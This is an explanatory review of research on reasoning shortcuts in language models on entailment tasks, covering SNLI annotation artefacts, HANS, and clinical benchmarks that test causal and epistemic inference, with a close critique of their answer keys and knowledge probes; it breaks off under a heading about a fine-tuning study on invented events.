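# Systematic reasoning shortcuts in language models on causal and epistemic inference

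## Entailment, shortcuts and what a correct inference requires

Natural language inference, also called recognising textual entailment, is the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. Researchers have used it since the mid-2000s to test how well programs understand text, and they now use it to test language models. The model receives a short text, the premise, and a second statement, the hypothesis, and must classify how the two relate.

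Models make some errors on this task repeatedly and in the same direction. A model may conclude that a drug worked from a report that patients got better after taking it, which is an error of causal inference (working out what brought something about). It may also accept a physician's diagnosis when test results point elsewhere. That is an error of epistemic inference, which concerns what people know, believe or have good reason to accept. A repeated error suggests that the model follows a fixed, faulty rule. But the same pattern can appear when the question is ambiguous or the official answer is disputable, so interpreting the errors requires knowing exactly what the task asks for.

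### Three labels, and more than one reading of them

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave the task its familiar form. They showed photo captions to about 2,500 online workers and asked for three new sentences per caption. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions offered these examples:

- "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true. The label is *entailment*.
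- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true. The label is *neutral*.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false. The label is *contradiction*.

The result was SNLI, a corpus of some 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. The labels depend on a convention about whether both sentences describe the same event. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other if they describe one event, but are neutral if they may describe two. Bowman and colleagues dealt with most such cases by having both sentences describe the same photo.

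It is harder to say what "definitely" means. On the strict reading, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible case in which the premise is true. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025), a study of clinical reasoning, defines entailment this way. It labels a pair of statements a contradiction if no possible case makes both true, and neutral if neither definition applies. Strict entailment can depend on the meanings of words as well as on logical form. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever "tall" and "thin" mean, while "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only given the meanings of "thin" and "overweight".

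The ordinary reading is looser. The US standards institute NIST ran a series of public contests on the task, and NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011) sets the bar at what, "typically, a human reading T would infer" to be most likely true, T being the text. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, object that this lets in too much. They would ask what a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring, and their examples show how far the definitions come apart:

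| Premise | Hypothesis | True in every possible case? | Would a reader think it most likely true? | Would a reader be justified in inferring it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are Algerians in Paris | There are Algerians in France | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most of the passengers survived | Some of the passengers died | No | Yes | Yes |
| John entered a million-ticket raffle | John lost the raffle | No | Yes | No |

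Paris could have ended up in another country, and "most survived" is still true if everyone did. John almost certainly lost the raffle, but somebody wins, and nothing in the text rules John out.

People who label these pairs disagree about this same distinction. In SNLI, agreement (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, had two radiologists label 552 pairs drawn from patient records. Most of their disagreements were between "definitely true" and "maybe true", with one clinician thinking of what generally holds and the other of an exception, such as a patient who lies. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) calls inferences that are likely but not certain "probabilistic enrichment".

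The labelling rules in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) state that "sounds likely" is not entailment. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues instead that the task was always meant to capture what a reasonable and informed person would infer, and that much of the disagreement over labels reflects legitimate differences of interpretation. Both positions are defensible, but it is not defensible to give a model instructions that fit the ordinary reading, mark it by the strict one, and then count each "likely" answer as a failure of reasoning. Neutral items need particular care because, according to *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026), the label covers unrelated sentences, hypotheses that are more specific than the premise, and inferences that only conversational context blocks.

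### What makes an error a shortcut

A shortcut, also called a heuristic, is a rule that goes from a surface cue to an answer without checking what the inference requires. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives an example. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by interpreting the passive correctly, or by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. We can find out which by swapping the nouns in the premise to get "The actor was paid by the judge". This premise no longer entails the hypothesis but still contains the same words, so a model that only matches words will still answer "entailment".

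Shortcuts produce systematic errors, which recur in the same direction whenever the cue is present, whereas random errors vary. Suppose a model answers one neutral item ten times. Four answers of "entailment", three of "neutral" and three of "contradiction" look like guessing, while nine of "entailment" and one of "neutral" look like a systematic error. Jullien and colleagues measure this as consistency, the share of answers that agree with the most common one, which is 0.4 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. High consistency on wrong answers is evidence against pure chance, but it doesn't identify the cause of the errors, because a model that sensibly applies the ordinary reading to a strictly marked test will be just as consistent as one that matches words.

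Low accuracy alone does not show that a model is using a shortcut. The evidence is a gap in performance between matched items with and without the suspected cue. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested Anthropic's model Claude on questions about complicated sentences, some plausible and some implausible. On hard questions at the sixth level of complexity, Claude scored 18.0% for plausible sentences and 15.6% for implausible ones. Both scores are very low and close together, which suggests that the questions were simply difficult. On easy questions at the same level, writing out a chain of thought (reasoning that precedes the answer) raised Claude's score by 48.9 points for implausible sentences but only 13.7 for plausible ones. This suggests that Claude had relied on plausibility when it answered without a chain of thought.

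### How shortcuts came to light

The early discoveries concerned models much smaller than today's, trained specifically for this task. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. Since the label describes a relation between the two sentences, a classifier that sees only one should do no better than always guessing the most common label. That guess scores about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI, a successor corpus with more kinds of text. The classifier scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

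The explanation was how workers had written the hypotheses. To contradict a caption quickly, they used "nobody" or "no", or mentioned a cat, since so many of the photos showed dogs. To write something true, they called a dog an "animal". For neutral sentences, they added a purpose or a cause. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artefacts and suspect that the example in the instructions encouraged some of them, as it contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

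An artefact in the data makes a shortcut available, but it doesn't prove that a given model uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test items by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled them correctly, and tested three full models on both subsets. The best of the three scored 93.4% on the easy subset of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard one. We would expect this gap if the model used the artefacts, but some of the hard items may also be harder for other reasons. A cue can also be part of a correct inference, as when a hypothesis replaces "dog" with the more general "animal".

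*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could guess labels from the hypothesis alone even when language models, rather than people, had written the data. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested language models' own inferences and found that they answered "entailment" more often when they took the hypothesis to be true from their training, even if a random premise had replaced the real one. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) replaced the premises of 279 mathematical pairs with one unrelated theorem, and four newer models correctly labelled essentially every hypothesis neutral. The result is clear, but the test was small and covered only mathematics.

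McCoy and colleagues went after the word-matching rule directly. In ordinary training data, overlap between premise and hypothesis nearly always goes with entailment: MultiNLI has 2,158 training examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Their test set, HANS, breaks that link. It contains 30,000 template-built pairs, half of them entailed and half not, and in every pair the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The pairs target three versions of the rule:

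- *Lexical overlap*: accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words. This wrongly gets from "The doctor was paid by the actor" to "The doctor paid the actor".
- *Subsequence*: accept any unbroken run of words. This gets from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced".
- *Constituent*: accept any complete grammatical unit. This gets from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept".

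On HANS, four models trained on MultiNLI, including Google's BERT, were nearly always right on the entailed pairs but mostly scored below 10% on the rest, where chance is 50%. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, scoring 76% overall, but their errors were spread evenly, with 75% correct on entailed pairs and 77% on the others. The models' uneven errors, which people did not share, are strong evidence that the models used a shortcut. HANS provides weaker evidence about which shortcut they used, because every constituent is also a subsequence and every subsequence is also a case of word overlap. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the errors disappeared, so the original training data contributed substantially to the failure.

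With standard training, BERT still gets only 9.5% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right in *UNMASK* (2026). Larger models do much better. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, report 82% on HANS for OpenAI's GPT-4o without any examples, against 52% for a BERT that answered "entailment" 94.7% of the time. Adding a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87% but cut its MultiNLI score from 91% to 75%, because the diagrams made it more likely to answer "not entailed" whether or not that was correct. A higher score on a test built to catch one bias can therefore come from the opposite bias.

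The best models now make few mistakes on explicit logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models, six of which judged the validity of syllogisms with over 95% accuracy. Causal and epistemic inferences require more than word order and logical form can supply.

### What a causal claim requires

To say that a treatment T caused an outcome Y is to compare two situations, one of which usually did not happen. Jullien and colleagues use the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

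Effect of T on Y = E[Y | do(T=1)] − E[Y | do(T=0)]

E stands for the average. The expression do(T=1) means someone gives everybody the treatment, whatever they would otherwise have done, and do(T=0) means nobody gets it. E[Y | T=1], without the "do", is the average of Y among people who happened to take the treatment.

Suppose that 1,000 people with a cold draw lots to decide who takes a herbal remedy. Half take it and half take nothing, and a week later 400 of the 500 in each group have recovered. Because drawing lots made the groups alike, these rates estimate the two terms of the formula, and the effect is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. Now suppose a text reports only that 80% of the people who took the remedy recovered within a week. "The remedy speeds recovery" is neutral given that text, because the figure is consistent with a remedy that works, does nothing or does harm, even though it sounds favorable.

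All 400 recoveries in the remedy group came after the remedy. Inferring from this that the remedy produced them is the post hoc fallacy. Order in time does matter, since nobody who recovered on Monday owes it to a dose taken on Tuesday. So the wrong order rules a cause out, but the right order cannot establish one. (Order of mention does neither. "She recovered on Friday; she had taken the remedy on Monday" puts the recovery first in the sentence and second in time.)

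A comparison group does not always show whether a remedy works. Suppose a cold remedy has no effect and people choose whether to take it. Half of all colds are mild, and 90% of mild colds but only 40% of severe ones clear up within a week. If 80% of takers have mild colds, their recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If only 20% of an equally large group of non-takers have mild colds, their rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. The remedy appears to raise recovery by 30 percentage points, but 65% would recover whether everyone took it or no one did. So E[Y | T=1] is 0.80, while E[Y | do(T=1)] is 0.65.

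Looser definitions of entailment can make a fallacious answer correct. On NIST's wording, this happens if typical readers commit the post hoc fallacy. Korman and colleagues' definition avoids the problem because it depends on what readers would be justified in inferring. They also let the standard vary with the group of readers, so a test for chemists may rely on knowledge of chemistry. A test about clinical trials can likewise rely on readers knowing what a control group is for, provided the instructions make this clear.

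### What a claim about knowledge requires

Assertion, belief, knowledge and evidence are easy to confuse when a text reports what someone thinks. An assertion is something a person says, but people lie, so the speaker may not believe it. A belief is something a person takes to be true, perhaps wrongly. Knowledge implies truth, so "He knows it is raining" entails that it is raining, while "He believes it is raining" does not. Evidence, such as a wet street, makes a claim more likely, and it can be weak or strong. The two sentences about rain differ only in the verb, and both contain "it is raining" as a complete clause, so the constituent shortcut would label both as entailment.

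Someone's word is often good evidence. If a physician writes that a patient has blood group O, and the text contains nothing else on the matter, a sensible reader accepts it. But if the text adds that two separate laboratory tests both typed the blood as A, this stronger evidence defeats the physician's statement, and continuing to accept it would be deference to assertion. Inferences from testimony can always be defeated in this way. Korman and colleagues illustrate the general point with "Bill is so responsible", which supports the conclusion that Bill is responsible unless the preceding sentence explains that he has forgotten to set his alarm again.

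Jullien and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The reader presumes each assertion is true unless stronger evidence contradicts it or it is implausible in itself. When two assertions conflict, the reader drops the less credible one, or answers "neutral" if neither is clearly more credible. In their example, a record gives a weight of 150 kg and a body mass index of 17, which would make the patient almost three metres tall. They write each assertion as K(p), which is awkward because K normally stands for knowledge, and nobody can know something false.

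The procedure also fits poorly with the strict definitions of the labels. Physicians make mistakes, so a diagnosis alone never strictly entails that the patient has the disease. Two laboratory tests can both be wrong, so they do not strictly rule out blood group O. "The patient has blood group O" would ordinarily be read as entailed before the test results arrive and contradicted afterwards, but under the strict definitions it is neutral throughout. A model that answers "neutral" to such an item may have failed to weigh the evidence, or it may have applied the definition literally.

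## Paired questions that separate knowledge from inference

A model that mislabels a clinical text may lack the medical knowledge the inference needs, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. To tell these apart, researchers can ask the model two questions about the same text, one that tests the inference and one that tests the fact or principle behind it. If the model answers the knowledge question correctly but gets the inference wrong, missing knowledge does not explain the error. This only works if the two questions are otherwise comparable and the answer key is correct.

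Jullien and colleagues built their clinical benchmark, published in August 2025, around such pairs. They wrote 40 items in the style of trial reports and patient records, ten in each of four families:

- *Causal attribution*: do the reported results show that a treatment worked?
- *Compositional grounding*: do the drug, dose, schedule and patient go together?
- *Epistemic verification*: which of several conflicting claims about a patient should a reader accept?
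- *Risk state abstraction*: which danger matters most, counting those that the text leaves unmentioned?

Each item has two knowledge probes, which are statements the model judges true or false. One applies the relevant principle correctly, and the other is a control that misapplies it, so a model can't do well by answering "true" every time.

The six models were OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's R1, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that anyone can download. Each model answered each item ten times with a direct prompt and ten times with a chain-of-thought prompt, for a total of 4,800 answers, not counting the probes.

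### Claims that a treatment worked

The causal items follow a template with two versions. In one, the premise gives an outcome measured a certain time after the first dose of a drug. In the other, it lists side effects. The hypothesis states that the drug improves the outcome or that the treatment was effective. No premise has a comparison group, so none supports the hypothesis. The template's label is "contradiction".

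In one item, 20 wounds are treated with silver sulfadiazine, an antibacterial cream, and 8 (40%) have fully closed by day 14. The hypothesis is that the cream "accelerates wound healing within two weeks". Some wounds would have closed without the cream, and the premise doesn't include that number. One response was "neutral", on the grounds that the premise "does not provide a baseline or control group". Another response to the same item was "entailment", with the explanation that 40% of the wounds had healed, "which supports the claim of accelerated healing".

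The matching probe is the statement that this outcome does not prove the cream works, because there is no comparison group. Models almost always labelled it true, and one wrote that a study without a comparison cannot separate the cream's effect from natural healing or placebo effects. The models could therefore recognise the principle, but they did not apply it in some of their answers.

Jullien and colleagues call this "causal heuristic drift". In their view, the models switch between sound causal logic and a shortcut that treats a reported response rate as proof that a drug works. They also found responses that avoided "entailment" for the bad reason that 40% seemed too low to be clinically meaningful. A model that reasons this way would presumably have accepted the claim at 90%, so even a correct label does not show that it looked for a comparison group.

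### Claims that rest on a physician's word

The epistemic template presents clinical findings, then has someone, often a physician, make a wrong diagnosis on inadequate evidence. The hypothesis asserts either the wrong diagnosis, labeled "contradiction", or the right one, labeled "entailment". Including both kinds is good design because a model that always answers "entailment" will get only the second kind right, while a model that defers to that person's diagnosis will get both wrong.

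One item describes a 25-year-old woman with fever, pain in her side and pain on urination. Her urine culture has grown *E. coli*, but the physician suggests that the pain is probably a pulled muscle and prescribes no antibiotics. The hypothesis is that she has a urinary tract infection, and the answer key gives "entailment". One response gave the same answer, with the comment "Despite the physician's suggestion, the symptoms and test results strongly support the diagnosis." Another called the hypothesis "reasonable based on objective evidence but [...] contradicted by the physician's assessment" and answered "contradiction".

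That last answer is wrong however we read the labels. The physician only offers a likely cause for the pain, and a woman with a pulled muscle can also have an infection. Even if everything the physician says is true, "contradiction" is not justified.

A follow-up paper, *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025), gives one of the clearest examples in the two papers of a model deferring to an assertion. A 45-year-old man has chest discomfort after meals and occasional regurgitation, a normal endoscopy and no cardiac symptoms, but his physician diagnoses a heart attack. The hypothesis to be judged is this wrong diagnosis. DeepSeek R1, reasoning without special instructions, wrote that there was no cardiac evidence but still answered "entailment" because the physician had made the diagnosis.

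The other two families follow the same plan. In a compositional item, a woman with diabetes and severely reduced kidney function takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day, and the hypothesis is that this will control her blood sugar, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The keyed answer is "contradiction", because at that level of kidney function the drug can cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. Jullien and colleagues think that models check the drug against the disease and against the dose, but never check all three together with the patient's kidney function. In a risk item, 20 of 70 patients had pain at the injection site and 3 had heart attacks, and the hypothesis is that the pain posed the highest risk. In some responses, the model agreed because pain was the most frequent event. The keyed answer is based on each event's probability multiplied by its harm, so it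 is right as long as a heart attack is more than about seven times as harmful as injection-site pain. Other risk items depend on illnesses the text never names. In one, a patient's months of nasal congestion, fatigue and muscle pain are meant to suggest a rare inflammation of the blood vessels.

### High scores on the probes, low scores on the items

The averages below come from the published scores of the six models under both prompts.

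| Family | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest score | Mean probe accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 46% | 7% (Llama, direct) to 77% (Gemini, direct) | 93% | 0.84 |
| Compositional grounding | 5% | 0% (o3 and GPT-4o-mini) to 19% (DeepSeek, chain of thought) | 96% | 0.87 |
| Epistemic verification | 24% | 8% (GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought) to 33% (Llama, direct) | 93% | 0.90 |
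| Risk state abstraction | 9% | 0% (o3) to 27% (Llama, chain of thought) | 86% | 0.85 |
| All four | 21% | | 92% | 0.87 |

Jullien and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 0.25 on the main items, but the 48 scores in their results table average 0.21. The accuracies in their appendix, 0.226 with a chain of thought and 0.196 without, also average 0.21. For the causal family, they report 0.49, but the scores in the table average 0.46. The corrections don't affect the argument, since the probe accuracy of 0.918 is far above any of these figures.

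Picking one of three labels at random would score 33%, and guessing on true-or-false probes would score 50%. Llama has the highest score in the epistemic family, but that score is exactly what guessing would give, and Llama scored only 58% on the matching probes, so it may have been guessing at both. The much stronger o3 scored 0% on every risk item under both prompts and on every compositional item. Guessing would not produce these scores, so o3 must have had a definite interpretation of these items that differed from the key.

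Asking for a chain of thought raised overall accuracy by three percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from the causal family, where the mean rose from 40% to 52%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 22% to 64% in that family, while GPT-4o fell from 32% to 24%. Accuracy in the other families barely changed. Jullien and colleagues suspect that much of the written reasoning justified an answer the model had already reached, although they cannot establish this by reading the reasoning.

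Later models did not do much better with plain prompts. The version of the follow-up that Jullien, Freitas and colleagues (2026) published in July 2026 has 200 items, and four models averaged about 23% on them with direct prompting. Two of the four, both since superseded, were new to the benchmark:

| Model, direct prompt | Causal | Compositional | Epistemic | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 4% | 26% | 90% |
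| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 0% | 18% | 49% |

GPT-4.1 got nearly all the risk items right, while the later GPT-5.1 got only half. Differences in general reasoning ability would not produce this pattern, so there must be a more specific cause, such as how each model interprets the word "risk" or "contradiction".

### Why high consistency suggests a rule

To interpret a consistency of 0.87, we need to know what guessing would produce. Suppose a model answers an item ten times and picks each of the three labels with equal probability. Its consistency will be above one third, because consistency is the share of answers that went to whichever label the model picked most often.

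There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 equally likely sequences of ten answers. The table sorts them by how often the most common label appears.

| Appearances of the most common label | Number of sequences |
|---|---|
| 4 | 22,050 |
| 5 | 23,436 |
| 6 | 10,080 |
| 7 | 2,880 |
| 8 | 540 |
| 9 | 60 |
| 10 | 3 |

The average number of appearances is

(4 × 22,050 + 5 × 23,436 + 6 × 10,080 + 7 × 2,880 + 8 × 540 + 9 × 60 + 10 × 3) ÷ 59,049 ≈ 4.93

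so guessing gives a consistency of about 0.49. Nine or more matching answers out of ten would turn up roughly once in 900 items. The models averaged 0.87 over hundreds of combinations of item, model and prompt, so they were certainly not guessing evenly.

A shortcut would produce consistent wrong answers on items built to defeat it. This is clearest in the compositional family, where accuracy was 5% and nearly all the repeated answers must therefore be wrong. The causal family is less clear, because about half the answers were correct and Jullien and colleagues don't report consistency separately for the items that models got wrong. The correct answers may have been consistent while the wrong ones varied a good deal, which would fit their description of drift.

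But consistency does not identify the rule. These very different models would all be highly consistent:

- One accepts whatever a physician asserts.
- One applies the strict definition of entailment and calls almost everything "neutral".
- One ignores the text and picks "entailment" 87% of the time at random. Its consistency would be about 0.87.

A model that answered "neutral" to all 40 items would be the most awkward case for the benchmark. No template has "neutral" as its label, so the model would score 1.00 for consistency and zero for accuracy. Jullien and colleagues take high consistency with low accuracy as evidence of shortcuts, and this would be an extreme form of that pattern.

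The sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words, also matters. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, regardless of how it reached that answer. Jullien and colleagues list temperature among the choices that might have changed their results.

### Contradiction or neutral

The wound item shows how much depends on the answer key. Under the strict definitions the paper adopts, the label should be "neutral", because 8 of the 20 wounds could have closed by day 14 whether or not the cream sped up healing.

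Jullien and colleagues themselves seem to consider "neutral" the correct label for this item. They write that the response that answered "neutral" correctly abstains from a causal inference, and they later give "neutral" as an example of a correct label. Yet the template for these items labels them "contradiction".

The probes also support "neutral". For the items about side effects, the true probe is that such events provide no information about how effective a treatment is. If so, a list of side effects leaves effectiveness open, which is what "neutral" means. A model that answered this probe correctly and applied the principle to the item would be marked wrong under the template's key, and the benchmark would record a gap between knowledge and reasoning even though the model had reasoned correctly.

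The label "contradiction" has some justification, because a reader might take "The treatment was effective" to mean that this trial showed it to be effective, which is false if the trial had no comparison group. The key is not arbitrary either, since three annotators in the follow-up labelled 50 items and agreed almost completely, with a score of 0.92. But their agreement shows only that people can apply the key consistently. The prompts in the original study name the three labels without defining them, so a model cannot infer from them that this benchmark treats "unsupported" as "contradicted".

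It would not learn that convention from existing clinical data. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, examined the corpus of patient records that Romanov and Shivade had introduced. They found that its contradictions tend to negate the premise or say that the patient is in good health, while its neutral hypotheses tend to add conditions and behaviours that accompany or cause the ones in the premise. "Silver sulfadiazine accelerates wound healing" does not negate anything about the 20 wounds, so it looks much more like the neutral sentences. For inference datasets in general, *Reverse-engineering NLI* (2026) distinguishes three readings of the labels and treats which one the data reflect as an empirical question.

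The follow-up adds to the confusion because Jullien and colleagues state that an unsupported causal claim is a contradiction, but they instruct the causal part of their new system, CARENLI, to answer "neutral" when a comparison group is missing. They also give "neutral" as the right answer to a worked example in which the premise lists only mild side effects and the hypothesis is that the drug was effective and well tolerated. With CARENLI, Gemini scored 98% on the causal items of an 80-item version, which is hard to explain if the system was answering "neutral" and the answer key was "contradiction". On the 200-item version, four models that received the causal instructions directly scored between 45% and 52%, about what we'd see if the answer key were "neutral" for half the items, though the models may also have made other mistakes.

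So it is uncertain which key produced the original causal scores, and the difference is large. If Jullien and colleagues scored the answers by the template, causal accuracy is the share of answers that were "contradiction", which is 46%. If "neutral" is actually correct, all of those answers were wrong, and the true accuracy is between 0% and 54%. Gemini's 77%, the best score in the family, would then become at most 23%, and Llama's 7%, the worst, could become as much as 93%. If they instead scored "neutral" as correct, the published figures stand and the template gives the wrong key.

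A breakdown of the wrong answers by label would resolve most of this, but neither the main text nor the appendix has one. We can still put an upper bound on the most important error, which is answering "entailment" on the causal items. A causal shortcut would give that answer, and it is wrong under either key. It can account for at most 54% of the causal answers on average, and for at most 23% of Gemini's and 27% of o3's with the direct prompt. So the stronger models mostly did not conclude that the treatment worked, although the paper gives the impression that models generally mistake a response rate for proof.

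The answer key has similar problems in the other families. Metformin may well lower the blood sugar of a woman with failing kidneys while also endangering her, so the premise does not rule out every benefit in the hypothesis. Jullien and colleagues could reply that their definitions only consider clinically plausible cases that comply with treatment protocols. That would let them set aside far-fetched explanations of a positive culture in the urinary infection example, but it would not help with the wound, because a cream that speeds healing is plausible. It would make the metformin problem worse. If no permitted case includes this patient on this dose, the premise is never true, and by the paper's formulas a premise that is never true both entails and contradicts every hypothesis.

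The families also differ in their standards for ruling something out. One risk item describes a woman with a mild fever and pain near the kidney but no cough, and the hypothesis is that pneumonia is ruled out. The expected answer is "contradiction", on the grounds that pneumonia is unlikely but no test has excluded it. The premise of the heart attack item likewise reports no test that would exclude a heart attack. By the standard of the pneumonia item, "The patient has myocardial infarction" should be neutral, but the expected answer is "contradiction". A model that applied one standard throughout the benchmark would therefore lose points on at least one item.

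Some answers are still wrong on any sensible reading of the labels, such as calling the urinary infection contradicted or concluding from 8 closed wounds that the cream works. These answers are the best evidence of shortcuts in the study, but they appear only as quoted examples, without counts.

### What the probes measure

The argument for a gap between knowledge and reasoning also depends on the probes, which differ from the main items in ways other than what they test.

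Most importantly, the probes name the flaw. To judge the wound item, a model has to notice that a comparison group is missing, realise that this matters and work out which label follows. The probe statement removes the first two steps by mentioning the missing group and giving it as the reason the result proves nothing. People also find it easier to agree with a criticism than to come up with it. A high probe score therefore shows that a model accepts the principle when it is pointed out, but not that the model would think to apply it unprompted.

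The wording of the probes may also reveal the answers. In the causal template, the true statement is that the results do "not prove" the drug effective, and the false one is that they prove it "despite the lack of a comparison group". In the compositional template, the true statement is a warning of harm, and the false one is a promise of benefit "with no risk" of that harm. In the risk template, the false statement is that a severe illness is "completely ruled out". A model could do well by accepting cautious statements and rejecting sweeping ones. Gururangan and colleagues found a similar problem in SNLI by hiding the premises, and the same test would work here. If models still scored around 90% without the premise, their scores would be weak evidence of clinical knowledge.

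The prompts differ as well. For the probes, Jullien and colleagues tell the model to use the premise "and established medical knowledge", but for the main items they ask only for the relationship between statement and premise. A model might reasonably interpret the first prompt as allowing outside knowledge and the second as excluding it. On the urinary infection item, such a model could answer "neutral" rather than diagnose from the text alone, even though it has the knowledge to interpret a positive culture.

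Finally, a probe can be true without answering the main question. For example, metformin could be dangerous for a patient and still lower her blood sugar. A fairer probe would state the disputed point, for instance that this patient should expect no benefit, and models might agree with it less readily.

A better comparison would keep the prompt, the labels and the permission to use medical knowledge the same, and change only whether the question mentions the flaw. If accuracy on the wound item jumped when the question mentioned the lack of a comparison group, we could say with some confidence that the model knew the principle but had failed to apply it.

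*Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that popular medical benchmarks mix questions that require several steps of reasoning with questions that a model can answer from memory, and it evaluates the two separately. It reports the largest declines in accuracy on the questions that relied heavily on reasoning, which fits the view that medical reasoning is more fragile than medical recall. But sorting questions into two groups does not establish, as the probes were meant to, that a model had the particular fact it needed for a question it got wrong.

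Jullien and colleagues argue from the gap in scores that the models lack structured internal representations of causes, evidence and risk, and that greater scale alone will not supply them. But they examined only the models' answers, and a model with excellent internal representations would give many of the same answers if it misunderstood the labels. In their list of limitations, they more carefully call the conclusions "indicative rather than definitive" because each family has only ten items. If a model gives the same answer to an item every time, that item moves its family score by ten points, and repeating the item ten more times adds almost no information. The ten items also share a template, so a flaw in the template can affect all of them.

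### Which shortcut

Even if we accept every label and probe, we cannot tell from the items which shortcut the models used, because the possible cues always appear together.

In the epistemic template, the clinical findings come first and the physician's wrong diagnosis comes last. A model that defers to physicians will get these items wrong, and so will a model that gives most weight to whatever it read last. To separate these explanations, one could put the physician's opinion before the test results or attribute the same opinion to a hospital visitor. Errors that depended on the opinion coming from a physician, rather than on its coming last, would be evidence of deference.

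The causal items have the same weakness. When the premise reports an outcome, the outcome always follows the treatment and always comes with a figure. A model would answer "entailment" on such an item if it committed the post hoc fallacy, or if it used a rule that accepts a treatment whenever enough patients respond. The table shows what each rule predicts for some variants of the wound item, where the hypothesis is that the cream speeds healing.

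| What the premise reports | Rule: "it came after the treatment" | Rule: "a high percentage responded" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of wounds closed within 14 days of the first application | Entailment | Entailment | Neutral |
| 5% closed within 14 days of the first application | Entailment | Not entailment | Neutral |
| 90% had already closed before the first application | Not entailment | Entailment | Neutral |
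| In a large randomised trial, 90% closed within 14 days with the cream and 50% without it | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment, on the ordinary reading |

Only the two middle rows distinguish between the rules. The benchmark varies the percentage from item to item, but it also changes the drug and the illness, and it has no items in which the outcome comes before the treatment. It also has no causal items like the last row, so a model that rejected every causal claim would appear to reason carefully.

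The two papers reflect this uncertainty by describing the shortcut as two different rules. In the original study, Jullien and colleagues say models read a numerical effect as proof of efficacy. In the follow-up, they write that models reduced causal claims to "temporal proximity". The responses that dismissed 40% as too low support the first rule, if we can take the models' written reasoning at face value.

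The items about side effects fit neither rule, because their premises report no improvement and no response rate. From a premise that a drug had caused only mild side effects, DeepSeek R1 concluded that the drug was "effective and well tolerated". It may have been following an even simpler shortcut, treating any good news as support for a favourable claim. That shortcut would also explain the "entailment" answer on the wounds without reference to time or numbers.

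## Training models on invented events

A model that concludes from 8 closed wounds that silver sulfadiazine speeds healing may be misreading the evidence or repeating something it learned about the cream in training. Invented events rule out the second explanation, because a model can't already have learned that "event10" causes "event12". If it makes this claim after training on a text about the two events, the claim must come from that text.

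Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) used this method on Llama 2, an older family of Meta models, in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*. They supplied the information by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new text) rather than in the prompt. They reasoned that anyone hoping to discover causes with a language model would train it on a large body of material, such as medical journals.

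### From a hidden graph to a score

The experiment, published in June 2024, has five steps:

1. A program draws causal arrows among 100 events. Three to six of the events have no cause, and most of the others have exactly one direct cause.
2. The program arranges the events in time so that causes always precede their effects. Many unrelated events also end up in a fixed order.
3. It writes 40,000 short scenarios, 36,000 for training and 4,000 for validation. For each one, it picks one or more causal chains and writes sentences about their events, such as "event40 happened before event28". The arrows themselves stay hidden.
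4. Separate copies of Llama 2 train on statements about time, about place, or about what would have happened otherwise.
5. For each pair of events joined by an arrow, the researchers compare three statements: X causes Y, Y causes X, and there is no causal relation between them.

In the last step, Joshi and colleagues score test statements instead of asking the model questions. Every statement ends in an event number, and its score is the probability the model assigns to that number given the rest of the sentence. For "event10 can cause event12", this is the probability of "12" after "event10 can cause event". They average the scores over several wordings of each statement, and the statement with the highest average counts as the model's answer. The published percentages for causal pairs are all multiples of 1/108, so there were evidently 108 such pairs.

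### The position shortcut

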